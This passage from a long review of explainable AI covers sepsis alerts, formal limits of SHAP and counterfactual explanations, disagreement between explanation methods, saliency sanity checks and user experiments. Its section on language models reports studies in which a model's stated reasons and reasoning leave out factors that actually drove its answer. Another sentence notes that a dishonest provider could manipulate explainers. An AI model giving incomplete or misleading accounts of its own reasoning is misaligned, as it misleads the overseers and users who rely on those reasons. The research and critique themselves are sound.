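The doctor can now decide how much weight to give the alert. For a patient like hers, the chance of sepsis after an alert is about 5%, not 25%. That is too high to ignore, but the alert alone is a poor reason to start antibiotics. She can check the drug chart to see whether her patient received the steroid. If not, her colleague's explanation doesn't apply, and she should be more worried about the white cell count. She can also examine the wound, send blood for testing and set a time to check the patient again.

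None of this context shows whether this woman has sepsis. The doctor needs domain evidence for that, meaning the examination and the test results. The doctor should also give the audit more weight than the eight earlier cases, because even if a fifth of such patients had sepsis, eight in a row without it would happen about 17% of the time. The comment about the steroid is useful because it gives the doctor something to check.

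### When colleagues and vendors mislead

A record of earlier decisions can spread a mistake. Suppose five doctors have dismissed the same kind of alert, and each is right 80% of the time. If they judged independently, the chance that all five were wrong is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If four of them copied the first, the chance is 1 in 5, but the record could look the same.

Showing what happened after each decision would expose some of these mistakes, but the outcome is often missing. When loan officers refuse seasonal workers, the bank never finds out which workers would have repaid. A long list of refusals may therefore look like sound judgment even though nobody has tested whether the refusals were right.

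People are more likely to copy a senior colleague. Some of those Ehsan and colleagues interviewed took the director's discount as permission to offer one themselves. A senior doctor's decision is informative because she has seen more patients, but her reason may not apply to the next patient. Some participants suggested showing only job titles or overall statistics. That would hide personal friendships, but a job title still reveals rank. A hospital could instead show colleagues' decisions only after the doctor has recorded her own view, as Hatherley and colleagues suggest for the model's advice.

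One security analyst said acting was less frightening if even one other person had done the same, because they would share the blame. Sharing the blame could help a nervous employee reject a bad recommendation, but it would protect her just as well if she and her colleague were both wrong.

Managers can also use the record to watch their staff. Most of the salespeople interviewed were happy to appear by name, but many of those who worked in health care or government had concerns. If doctors expect trouble for overruling the program, they may overrule it less often or write comments mainly to protect themselves, and the record will mislead the next reader. Busy doctors may not write comments at all. Older entries may describe a version of the model that the vendor has since changed.

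An institutional explanation has a different weakness, which is that the institution writes it. A vendor can truthfully report that it consulted doctors, hired ethicists and cares about fairness, without mentioning that the system failed in one ward. One of Vereschak and colleagues' interviewees said that people trusted Tesla's products because they liked Elon Musk, even if the products did not benefit them. The most useful parts of an institutional explanation are therefore those that an outsider can check, such as the date of the last audit, who did it and how many errors it found in each group of patients. Selbst and Barocas's design records have a similar advantage if developers write them as they make their choices, before they know which ones they will have to defend.

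Even an honest statement could make doctors less careful. Ferrario and Loi argue in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) that trusting a system means monitoring it less. If so, an institutional explanation that increases trust will lead doctors to check fewer outputs, which saves time when the system is reliable for the patient but is dangerous when it isn't. Ferrario and Loi add that one reason patients can trust a doctor who uses AI is that she does not trust it completely.

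### What experiments have measured

Few controlled studies have tested context about people, and the available results concern trust or influence rather than the quality of decisions. Participants in *In AI We Trust?* (2019) read about imagined decision-making processes, some of which included information about decisions made for other people. This information increased trust only slightly. One participant said that without it, a judge could not tell whether a recommendation was consistent with others.

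In the closest test in medicine, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases. Depending on the case, they saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or the suggestion with a simple feature attribution. The AI's suggestion significantly changed what they prescribed, but the other doctors' doses did not. Adding the attribution did not increase the suggestion's influence.

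This is some evidence that doctors do not automatically copy their peers. But the screen showed doses, whereas the people in Ehsan and colleagues' interviews cared most about why their colleagues had acted and what had happened as a result. The experiment also measured how much the doctors changed their doses, not whether the changes led to better treatment.

Researchers could test whether context improves decisions by giving four groups of doctors the same set of sepsis alerts. One group would also see an attribution, one an institutional explanation, one colleagues' records, and one nothing extra. The set would have to include cases where the colleagues had been wrong and patients unlike those in the audit. The researchers could then count how often doctors in each group treated patients who had sepsis and how often they withheld antibiotics from those who did not.

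## Whether an explanation tells the user anything reliable about the model

Clinical studies, comparable cases and colleagues' records come from outside the model, while a post-hoc explanation is supposed to add something about the model itself. Someone who has seen a refusal and its explanation should at least know more about the model's behaviour than someone who has seen only the refusal. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues turn this requirement into a definition and prove that popular methods often fail to meet it.

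### What an explanation rules out

The user starts with some background knowledge, such as that the bank uses a decision tree. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all models that fit this knowledge, $f$ the bank's actual model and $x_0$ the applicant. Once the user sees the output, she can discard every model that would have given a different one, which leaves

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

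The explanation $E(f,x_0)$ lets her discard the models that it doesn't fit, which leaves

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : E(f,x_0)\text{ is also a valid explanation of } g \text{ at } x_0\}$$

Discarding a few models may teach her nothing useful, because the remaining ones could still treat everyone else in any way at all. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample $S$ of other applicants and consider every combination of outputs that each set of models could give them. They call an explanation informative if, for large enough samples,

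$$\Pr\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out at least one combination of outputs for the people in the sample.

Suppose a credit model uses only income and refuses an applicant who earns $40,000. The bank tells her that the model would have approved her at $45,000, which is a counterfactual explanation. Three other applicants earn $30,000, $50,000 and $60,000.

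| What the user knows about the model | Possible decisions for the three others, before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It approves everyone above a single cut-off | 3 | 1 |
| Nothing | 8 | 8 |

If the model approves everyone above a single income cut-off, the refusal shows that the cut-off is at least $40,000. The model must then refuse the person earning $30,000, but it could approve both of the others, only the one earning $60,000, or neither. The counterfactual shows that the cut-off is below $45,000, so the model must approve both. If the model could follow any rule, it might approve people at exactly $45,000 and refuse them at $45,001, so all eight combinations of decisions for the three people are still possible.

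An applicant who hears that she needed $45,000 will naturally assume that $46,000 would also be enough. That conclusion depends on her belief that the model is simple, and the explanation doesn't confirm that it is.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for SHAP, counterfactuals, gradient explanations and anchors. A gradient explanation lists how steeply the output rises or falls with each feature at the applicant's exact values. An anchor is a rule, such as "income under $45,000 and at least two late payments", together with the share of people meeting it who get the same output as the applicant.

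| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a limited slope | the slope is limited and also changes slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is a decision tree, however deep |
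| Counterfactual found by ordinary search | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the slope is limited and the user also learns the score at the counterfactual |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | the model is a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for gradients shows that any smooth model can be changed within a tiny region around the applicant so that its slope at her position takes any value, while its outputs for everyone in the sample stay the same. Limiting how steep the slope can be doesn't prevent this, because the slope can still change from one permitted value to another over a one-cent difference in income. But if the slope can change only slowly, it must stay roughly the same for people similar to the applicant, so the explanation restricts how the model can treat them.

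SHAP draws on more of the model's behaviour, since it runs the model on inputs that mix the applicant's values with other people's. But her SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with hers. A deep enough tree can put every other person in the sample in a separate tiny branch that contains none of those inputs. Their outputs can then change without altering her chart, as long as the average stays the same.

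The result also holds for additive models, which give each feature its own score and add up the scores. SHAP works best on these models because it recovers exactly how far each feature's score is above or below its average. But if scores can change by any amount between nearby values, a user can't learn anything certain about how the model treats someone earning $40,001 from a correct SHAP chart for someone earning $40,000.

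Users can learn more about the model from a counterfactual that comes with a guarantee. If $45,000 is certain to be the nearest income that changes the decision, the model must refuse everyone between $35,000 and $45,000, however complicated it is. Ordinary search gives no such guarantee, but a limit on how fast the score changes with income can also support firm conclusions. Suppose the model approves scores above zero, the score at $45,000 is 0.20, and the score can't change by more than 0.05 per $1,000 of income. Then the model must approve everyone who earns between $41,000 and $49,000.

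Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, although the proof for anchors requires rules that don't overlap. An auditor with 10,000 SHAP charts from a decision tree of unlimited depth still couldn't be certain how the tree would treat the next applicant.

### How strict the definition is

These theorems concern what a user can rule out with certainty, but people often act on less than certainty. Suppose an anchor has 95% precision, meaning that the model would refuse a randomly chosen person who meets the rule 95% of the time. That is useful to know, but Günther and colleagues' definition still counts the anchor as uninformative for deep trees, because everyone in a particular sample could be an exception. They leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work.

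The definition is also lenient. A decision tree 20 levels deep can have 1,048,576 end points, each with its own output. The applicant's prediction reveals the output at one end point, and a counterfactual reveals the output at another. The counterfactual counts as informative under the definition, but the applicant still does not know the outputs at over a million other end points. So Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Their results cover tables of data, not images or text.

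Günther and colleagues recommend adding information about how simple or stable the model is. A bank that gives applicants a counterfactual could also state a verified limit on how fast the score can change as the inputs change. Günther and colleagues still consider uninformative explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs in code.

The theorems give some support to Rudin's case for interpretable models, since a bank with a very shallow tree could show people the tree. But a stable model can still be unreadable. Researchers have trained neural networks with a limited slope, and such a network may have far too many weights for anyone to follow. A counterfactual with its score would tell the user something about the network that she could not learn by reading it.

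### Tests on trained networks

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examined both the theory and some trained networks. The trained networks are important because a theorem about every possible model would matter little if training produced only well-behaved ones. The researchers asked whether a feature attribution could show if raising a feature would increase or decrease the output, and if the output responds to small changes in that feature at all.

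Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and a method called Integrated Gradients, whose credits add up to the difference between the output and its average or baseline value. It also requires that when a model merely adds up separate effects, each feature gets the credit it would get alone. For any way of reading such an attribution,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If the question is whether the output falls as income rises, sensitivity is the worst-case chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly answering no. Someone who ignores the chart and tosses a coin gets 50% on both. No rule for reading the chart can guarantee a better combination across all the models a reasonably large neural network could represent.

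When a model uses only income, an applicant's SHAP value for income is her approval score minus the average score. If her score is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the SHAP value is +0.1, whether a small raise would increase her score or reduce it.

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tables of data, one of them on credit approval, and three collections of images. They trained ten networks on each and explained 20 examples per network. To get the right answers to check the explanations against, they made 20 copies of each example, varied one feature slightly and ran the network on them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

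This is strong evidence against using a SHAP chart to advise an applicant on what to change. The image results apply less directly to saliency maps in hospitals, because Bilodeau and colleagues tested single pixels, while a doctor looks at whole regions.

They suggest running the model repeatedly instead. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output's slope never exceeds $L$. She runs the model on $n$ random values of the feature. Her chance of detecting an effect, if there is one, is at least

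$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a hospital's watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs give a chance of over 90%. A bank's engineers can easily do that many runs, but an applicant who has only a letter can't. The guarantee also depends on a known limit on the slope, much as Günther and colleagues' positive results do.

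### When methods disagree

Data scientists often get different reasons when they run several explanation methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often met such disagreements. One had seen a loan refusal for which one method counted a past bankruptcy in favour of refusal and another counted it against refusal. This data scientist would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. The model and the applicant were the same in both cases, so the data scientist was judging the prediction by which explanation seemed more plausible.

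Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on the COMPAS data, German credit records, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. When the methods ranked the 11 most important words in a news article, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

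Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME estimates how the output changes across inputs similar to the applicant's, while SHAP compares her with other people. But a loan officer sees similar bar charts and may not know that they show different things. When Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists how they chose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know.

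One response is to train the model so that different explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement during training. This would spare users the confusion of conflicting charts, but two methods can agree and both answer the user's question poorly.

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated credit scores from a known formula and trained several accurate models on them. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than past delinquencies, with average SHAP values of 25 and 24. One model reversed the order, with values of 22.6 and 25.4. Both sets of values could be faithful, one to the formula and the other to the model. If that model rejects an applicant, the applicant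 needs the model's values, even though the formula's values describe credit risk better.

### Saliency maps and hidden cues

A saliency map can look right even if it has almost nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so any map that depends on the learning should have changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any model or training.

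Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, the method in the dermatology interface. Passing shows that a map depends on the network, but not that it marks the right regions. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several layers were randomized, people could still make out a bird in its maps, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the label no longer matched the original. A doctor who judged the map by eye could have missed the difference.

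According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), factors other than the model can affect how much a map changes in the test. The paper describes specially designed tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well. A method that fails on one set of photographs may therefore pass on another task, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own scans.

Developers also use explanations to find out whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works by planting a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues in x-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand x-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and a network trained on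 these images learned to use it.

The saliency maps often highlighted a visible tag. If the person inspecting the network looked only at images without the tag, the maps gave little sign of a problem. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background. The maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the network did not use it. A map that highlights a ruler beside a mole is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may be a false alarm.

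In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Some saw only the network's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people who had not been warned about possible cues, the median rating for faulty networks was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of them, so the explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the networks. Among people who had been warned, only one method lowered the median to 2. That method measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect the cue.

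Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 with a planted cue and 100 without. A separate program then learned to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. Given heat maps from networks it had not seen before, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it had practised on other networks with the same cue, and a doctor who doesn't know what the cue is has not had that practice.

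All these tests assume an honest provider, but a dishonest one can manipulate explainers so that they conceal the model's real grounds.

### Reasons that language models write

A written rationale can be tested in a similar way, by changing the factors it mentions. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (September 2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY did this with three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, counting each level as a separate model. In one task, the models matched 100 invented clients to one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 facts about each client. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 invented messages to a chatbot from 1 to 5. Each message contained three or four kinds of risky content, such as personal data or a request for illegal advice.

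With each answer, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most, in order. Pawar and colleagues then measured every factor's influence in two ways:

- For necessity, they changed only that factor, for instance by moving a client from the lowest income bracket to the highest. The score is the share of runs in which the model's answer changed.
- For sufficiency, they kept that factor and hid the other client facts, or removed the other risky content from the message. The score is the share of runs in which the answer stayed the same.

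They ran each altered input three times. The table gives averages across the eight models.

| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a message |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between the stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Answers that left out a factor with higher necessity than one they named | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Answers that left out a factor with higher sufficiency than one they named | 58.1% | 8.9% |

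The stated reasons were better than arbitrary ones, but a user could not rely on them to include the three strongest factors. In the message task, the models' stated reasons included attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards more often than any other risk, although harmful requests affected the ratings more. A supervisor who counted the stated reasons would have misjudged what drove the ratings.

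The omission rates for advisers probably make the rationales look worse than they were. Each client had 15 unnamed facts, and with only three runs per fact, the highest score among them will often exceed the lowest score among the three named facts by luck. The message task had at most one or two unnamed risks to compare. More reasoning reduced GPT-5.4's omissions on sufficiency in the adviser task from 76% of answers with reasoning turned off to 40% at the highest setting, but its ranking of reasons did not improve steadily.

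Consistent explanations still need such a test. When Pawar and colleagues made the models choose reasons from a fixed list, the models gave much more stable answers to repeated questions, but a model can give the same incomplete set of reasons every time.

In the May 2026 position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang asks what evidence is needed to count a language model's rationale for a human decision as an explanation. A model might correctly predict which gamble a person will choose and add that she fears losses more than she values gains. This shows that the model can predict choices and write sensible reasons, but not that fear of losses caused the choice. The model could have predicted the choice from other patterns and then attached a phrase from a psychology textbook.

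Wang proposes four requirements that apply equally well to a rationale for a credit model's output. One such rationale might be a language model's statement that the credit model refused an applicant because of her late payments.

1. The claim must be specific. Here it is that the late payments led to the refusal, which is more definite than a general remark about her "payment profile".
2. The evidence must rule out a mere storyteller. If a language model that saw only the application and the refusal would write the same sentence, the sentence is no evidence of how the credit model works.
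3. The test must suit the claim. Here, someone could remove the late payments and run the credit model again.
4. The conclusion must stay within what the test covered, which may be only this applicant.

The reasoning that a language model writes before answering would not reliably show how it reached its answer either. Wang cites evidence that this reasoning often leaves out factors the model used, and that the model may determine its answer before writing much of the reasoning.

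### Treating an explanation as a list of claims to test

Pawar and colleagues conclude that users should treat a rationale as "a set of testable claims". This is the best reply to the negative results, because an explanation doesn't have to be reliable if someone checks it before acting on it. In the earlier Shapley example, the chart showed that debt contributed nothing, although a different debt would have changed the decision. An officer who took the chart as a claim that debt made no difference could have tested it by running the model with other debt amounts, and found that some of them led to approval.

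An explanation is more useful when there are more possible tests to choose from. With 18 facts about a client, an engineer can change each one in turn in 18 runs and hardly needs an explanation to decide where to start. A good hint saves more work when she is testing pairs of facts, of which there are 153, or regions of a medical image, which are far too numerous to cover one by one. Covering a highlighted region and running the model again can still mislead, because the patch itself may affect the output.

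Tests of an explanation should include some factors that the explanation leaves out. If it gives three reasons, an engineer who tests only those may confirm all three and still miss a fourth that had more effect on the output.

A doctor seeing a patient usually has neither the time nor the access to run such tests. The hospital would have to run them beforehand, on its own model and patient data, and tell her how often the kind of explanation she sees was true of the model.

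## Whether explanations improve decisions in controlled experiments

Even a doctor who knows that a saliency map usually reflects the model accurately may not make better use of the model's advice. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing people who see only the model's output with people who also see an explanation. Most of these experiments use feature attributions or saliency maps, and researchers have tested written rationales separately.

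### Counting right and wrong advice

When there are only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, anyone who overrides wrong advice ends up with the right answer. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $r$ the share of right advice that people follow, and $o$ the share of wrong advice that they override. Then

$$\text{share of right decisions}=a\,r+(1-a)\,o$$

Suppose a credit model correctly judges 80 of every 100 applicants, and a loan officer sees its advice first without explanations and then with them.

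| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Advice followed in total | 72 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The explanations led the officer to follow more advice, and she would probably say she trusts the model more. But she accepted four more wrong recommendations as well as four more right ones, so her accuracy didn't change.

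Whether explanations improve accuracy in an experiment also depends on how often the AI is right. If the officer behaved the same way with a model that was right half the time, explanations would lower her accuracy from 70% to 62.5%. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would raise it from 79% to about 83%.

An experiment can't detect overreliance if all the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy but acknowledges that its participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded them to accept all advice would therefore have led to 100% accuracy.

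A fair test also needs a group that sees the AI's output without an explanation. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise a well-known study of five anaesthetists for lacking such a group. The anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than with no help. The study is good evidence that the model and explanations together help, but the model's predictions alone might have helped just as much.

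### Fraud analysts, tested twice

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much a test's design can matter. The analysts review purchases from an online retailer when a model's fraud score is too high for automatic approval but too low for rejection.

In the earlier experiment, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) first showed the analysts only the details of each purchase, then added the fraud score, and finally a feature attribution listing the six most influential features. The attributions came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. The score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy.

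Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work, using purchases the analysts hadn't seen before. They also added two placebo explanations. One listed features chosen at random from those the model uses, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last digits of the customer's IP address.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021 | Accuracy in 2022 | Revenue lost in 2022 | Seconds per purchase in 2022 |
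|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and fraud score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant facts | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

This time the score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations significantly changed their accuracy or the revenue lost, and the real explanations, as a group, slowed the analysts down. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

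Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the reversal. A likely cause is the share of fraud. Half the purchases Jesus and colleagues selected were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the purchases analysts normally review. Analysts used to the real share approve most of what they see. Someone who approved 80% of purchases at random would be right 71% of the time if 15% were fraudulent, but only 50% of the time if half were. In the 2021 experiment, analysts who saw the score without explanations caught only a quarter of the frauds, which left their accuracy close to 50%.

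That low figure made the explanations look good by comparison, but it came from only 200 purchases, so its margin of error was about seven percentage points. No single explanation method in the 2021 experiment differed significantly from the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 purchases for each condition. They also let the analysts pass suspicious purchases to a senior colleague, as they can at work, instead of forcing them to approve or decline.

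The two experiments also measured success differently. Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, but a retailer loses more from a large fraud than from a small one, and more from approving a fraud than from blocking a good customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost:

$$\frac{0.8\times\text{value of good purchases blocked}+3\times\text{value of frauds approved}}{4\times\text{value of all good purchases}}$$

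The 4 in the denominator is the purchase's value plus three times that value in expected future business. Blocking a good purchase is assumed to have a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so the expected loss is $0.5+0.1\times3=0.8$ times the purchase's value. The penalty of 3 for approving a fraud is based partly on what the analysts said about its consequences.

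Accuracy is particularly misleading here because approving every purchase would be right about 85% of the time, more often than in any result in the table. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy but lost the most revenue, though the differences from showing the score alone were not statistically significant. The change of measure can't fully explain the reversal, because the score's effect on accuracy also changed direction.

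Explanations made the analysts more confident. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They could tell sensible explanations from placebos, which they rated as much poorer information, but their decisions were no better with the sensible ones. In interviews, they said explanations helped them decide where to look, but they wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their organisation's past decisions.

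Both experiments had only three participants, who saw the conditions in a fixed order. Practice may have made the analysts faster at ignoring explanations by the time they reached the placebos. The result is strong evidence about these analysts' work, but it doesn't show that attributions never help.

### Explanations of faulty advice

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize a faulty model by giving hospital clinicians some deliberately biased models. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest x-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw them without.

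The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. An unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*. A biased model significantly reduced their accuracy, even when the explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant information. The researchers say in Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models".

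This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on explanations as a safeguard, because the evidence of bias was visible on the screen. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. For example, a highlighted patch on an x-ray can alert a clinician to a problem with the model only if the clinician knows that the patch is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

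A misleading explanation can make people follow bad advice more closely. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each score.

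Applicants whose scores were too low also had incorrect charts. One chart showed a negative bar for an applicant's English, although his CV said he was fluent. The researchers had hoped that people would compare the chart with the CV and notice the mistake. Instead, people who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

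People with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that simply having an explanation may have convinced people. But they found the effect in an exploratory analysis, not a planned one, and only about 40% of participants had ever selected job applicants. The researchers also made the charts by hand, so the experiment shows how people react to a plausible explanation of a wrong score, not how often real methods produce one.

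Saliency maps seem to do little harm when the AI's advice is mostly correct, but they often don't help much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the surgeons saw the maps last. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment with chest x-rays, physicians who saw a saliency map did no better overall than those who saw only the diagnosis.

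The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of those measured something other than decisions. One found that its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations more than LIME and another attribution method. Liking an explanation is poor evidence that it helps, as the fraud analysts' confidence showed.

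### Explaining a model's bias to people deciding on parole

Some explanations describe a model's faults instead of leaving the user to infer them. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested charts showing whether a model was biased against black or white people, by how much, and which features contributed. They asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on the COMPAS data. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with AI advice and a chart. The order of the conditions varied between people.

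The study used no real model. The advice was right exactly half the time, and a random-number generator produced the charts. This let the researchers control what people saw, but it also meant the charts contained no useful information about the advice.

Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The paper's other figures imply that, without charts, people followed about 68% of the right advice and overrode 51% of the wrong advice. With charts, they followed 66% and overrode 53%. So the charts made almost no difference to how well people could tell right advice from wrong.

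Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between male and female candidates, and between black and white candidates. Both differences were much smaller with the charts than when people decided alone.

The trouble is that these gaps shrink automatically when people make more decisions. Someone with no bias at all who judges four men and four women may easily get three of the men and only two of the women right, a gap of 25 percentage points. If an unbiased person is right 60% of the time and judges $n$ people in each group, the average gap due to chance is roughly

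$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.6\times0.4}{n}}$$

| Condition | Decisions per group | Average gap from chance alone | Reported gap by sex | Reported gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| AI advice | 8 | 19 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| AI advice and chart | 16 | 14 points | 11 points | 11 points |

Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as almost all of those reported, and they would fall in the same way. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the difference in the number of decisions between conditions would not matter, but the table suggests that it does. An experiment with the same number of decisions in every condition could settle the question.

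The paper also reports that decisions to deny parole were right 45% of the time without AI and 63% with the charts. The 45% figure is suspiciously low, because half the candidates had reoffended and people were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. Averaging across individuals, some of whom denied parole only once or twice, or never, probably distorted the figure.

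### How much an explanation could have helped

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results on decisions made with AI. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports that about half of these results involved explanations, and that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

An average like this combines very different tasks. In some, the explanation may have been poor, while in others even a perfect explanation could have added little because people were already doing nearly as well as the information allowed. Guo and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases by calculating the best result anyone could achieve.

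They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every fact in a file relates to the outcome. Let $x$ be the file, $s$ the true state of affairs, such as whether an applicant will repay, and $u(d,s)$ the score for making decision $d$ when $s$ is true. The ideal decision-maker's average scores with and without the file are

$$R_{\text{file}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_d\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d,s)\mid x\bigr]\Bigr],\qquad R_{\text{none}}=\max_d\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d,s)\bigr]$$

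She can pick the best decision for each applicant if she has the file, but has to make the same decision for everyone if she doesn't. The difference between her scores in these two cases is the most that the information in the file can add to her score.

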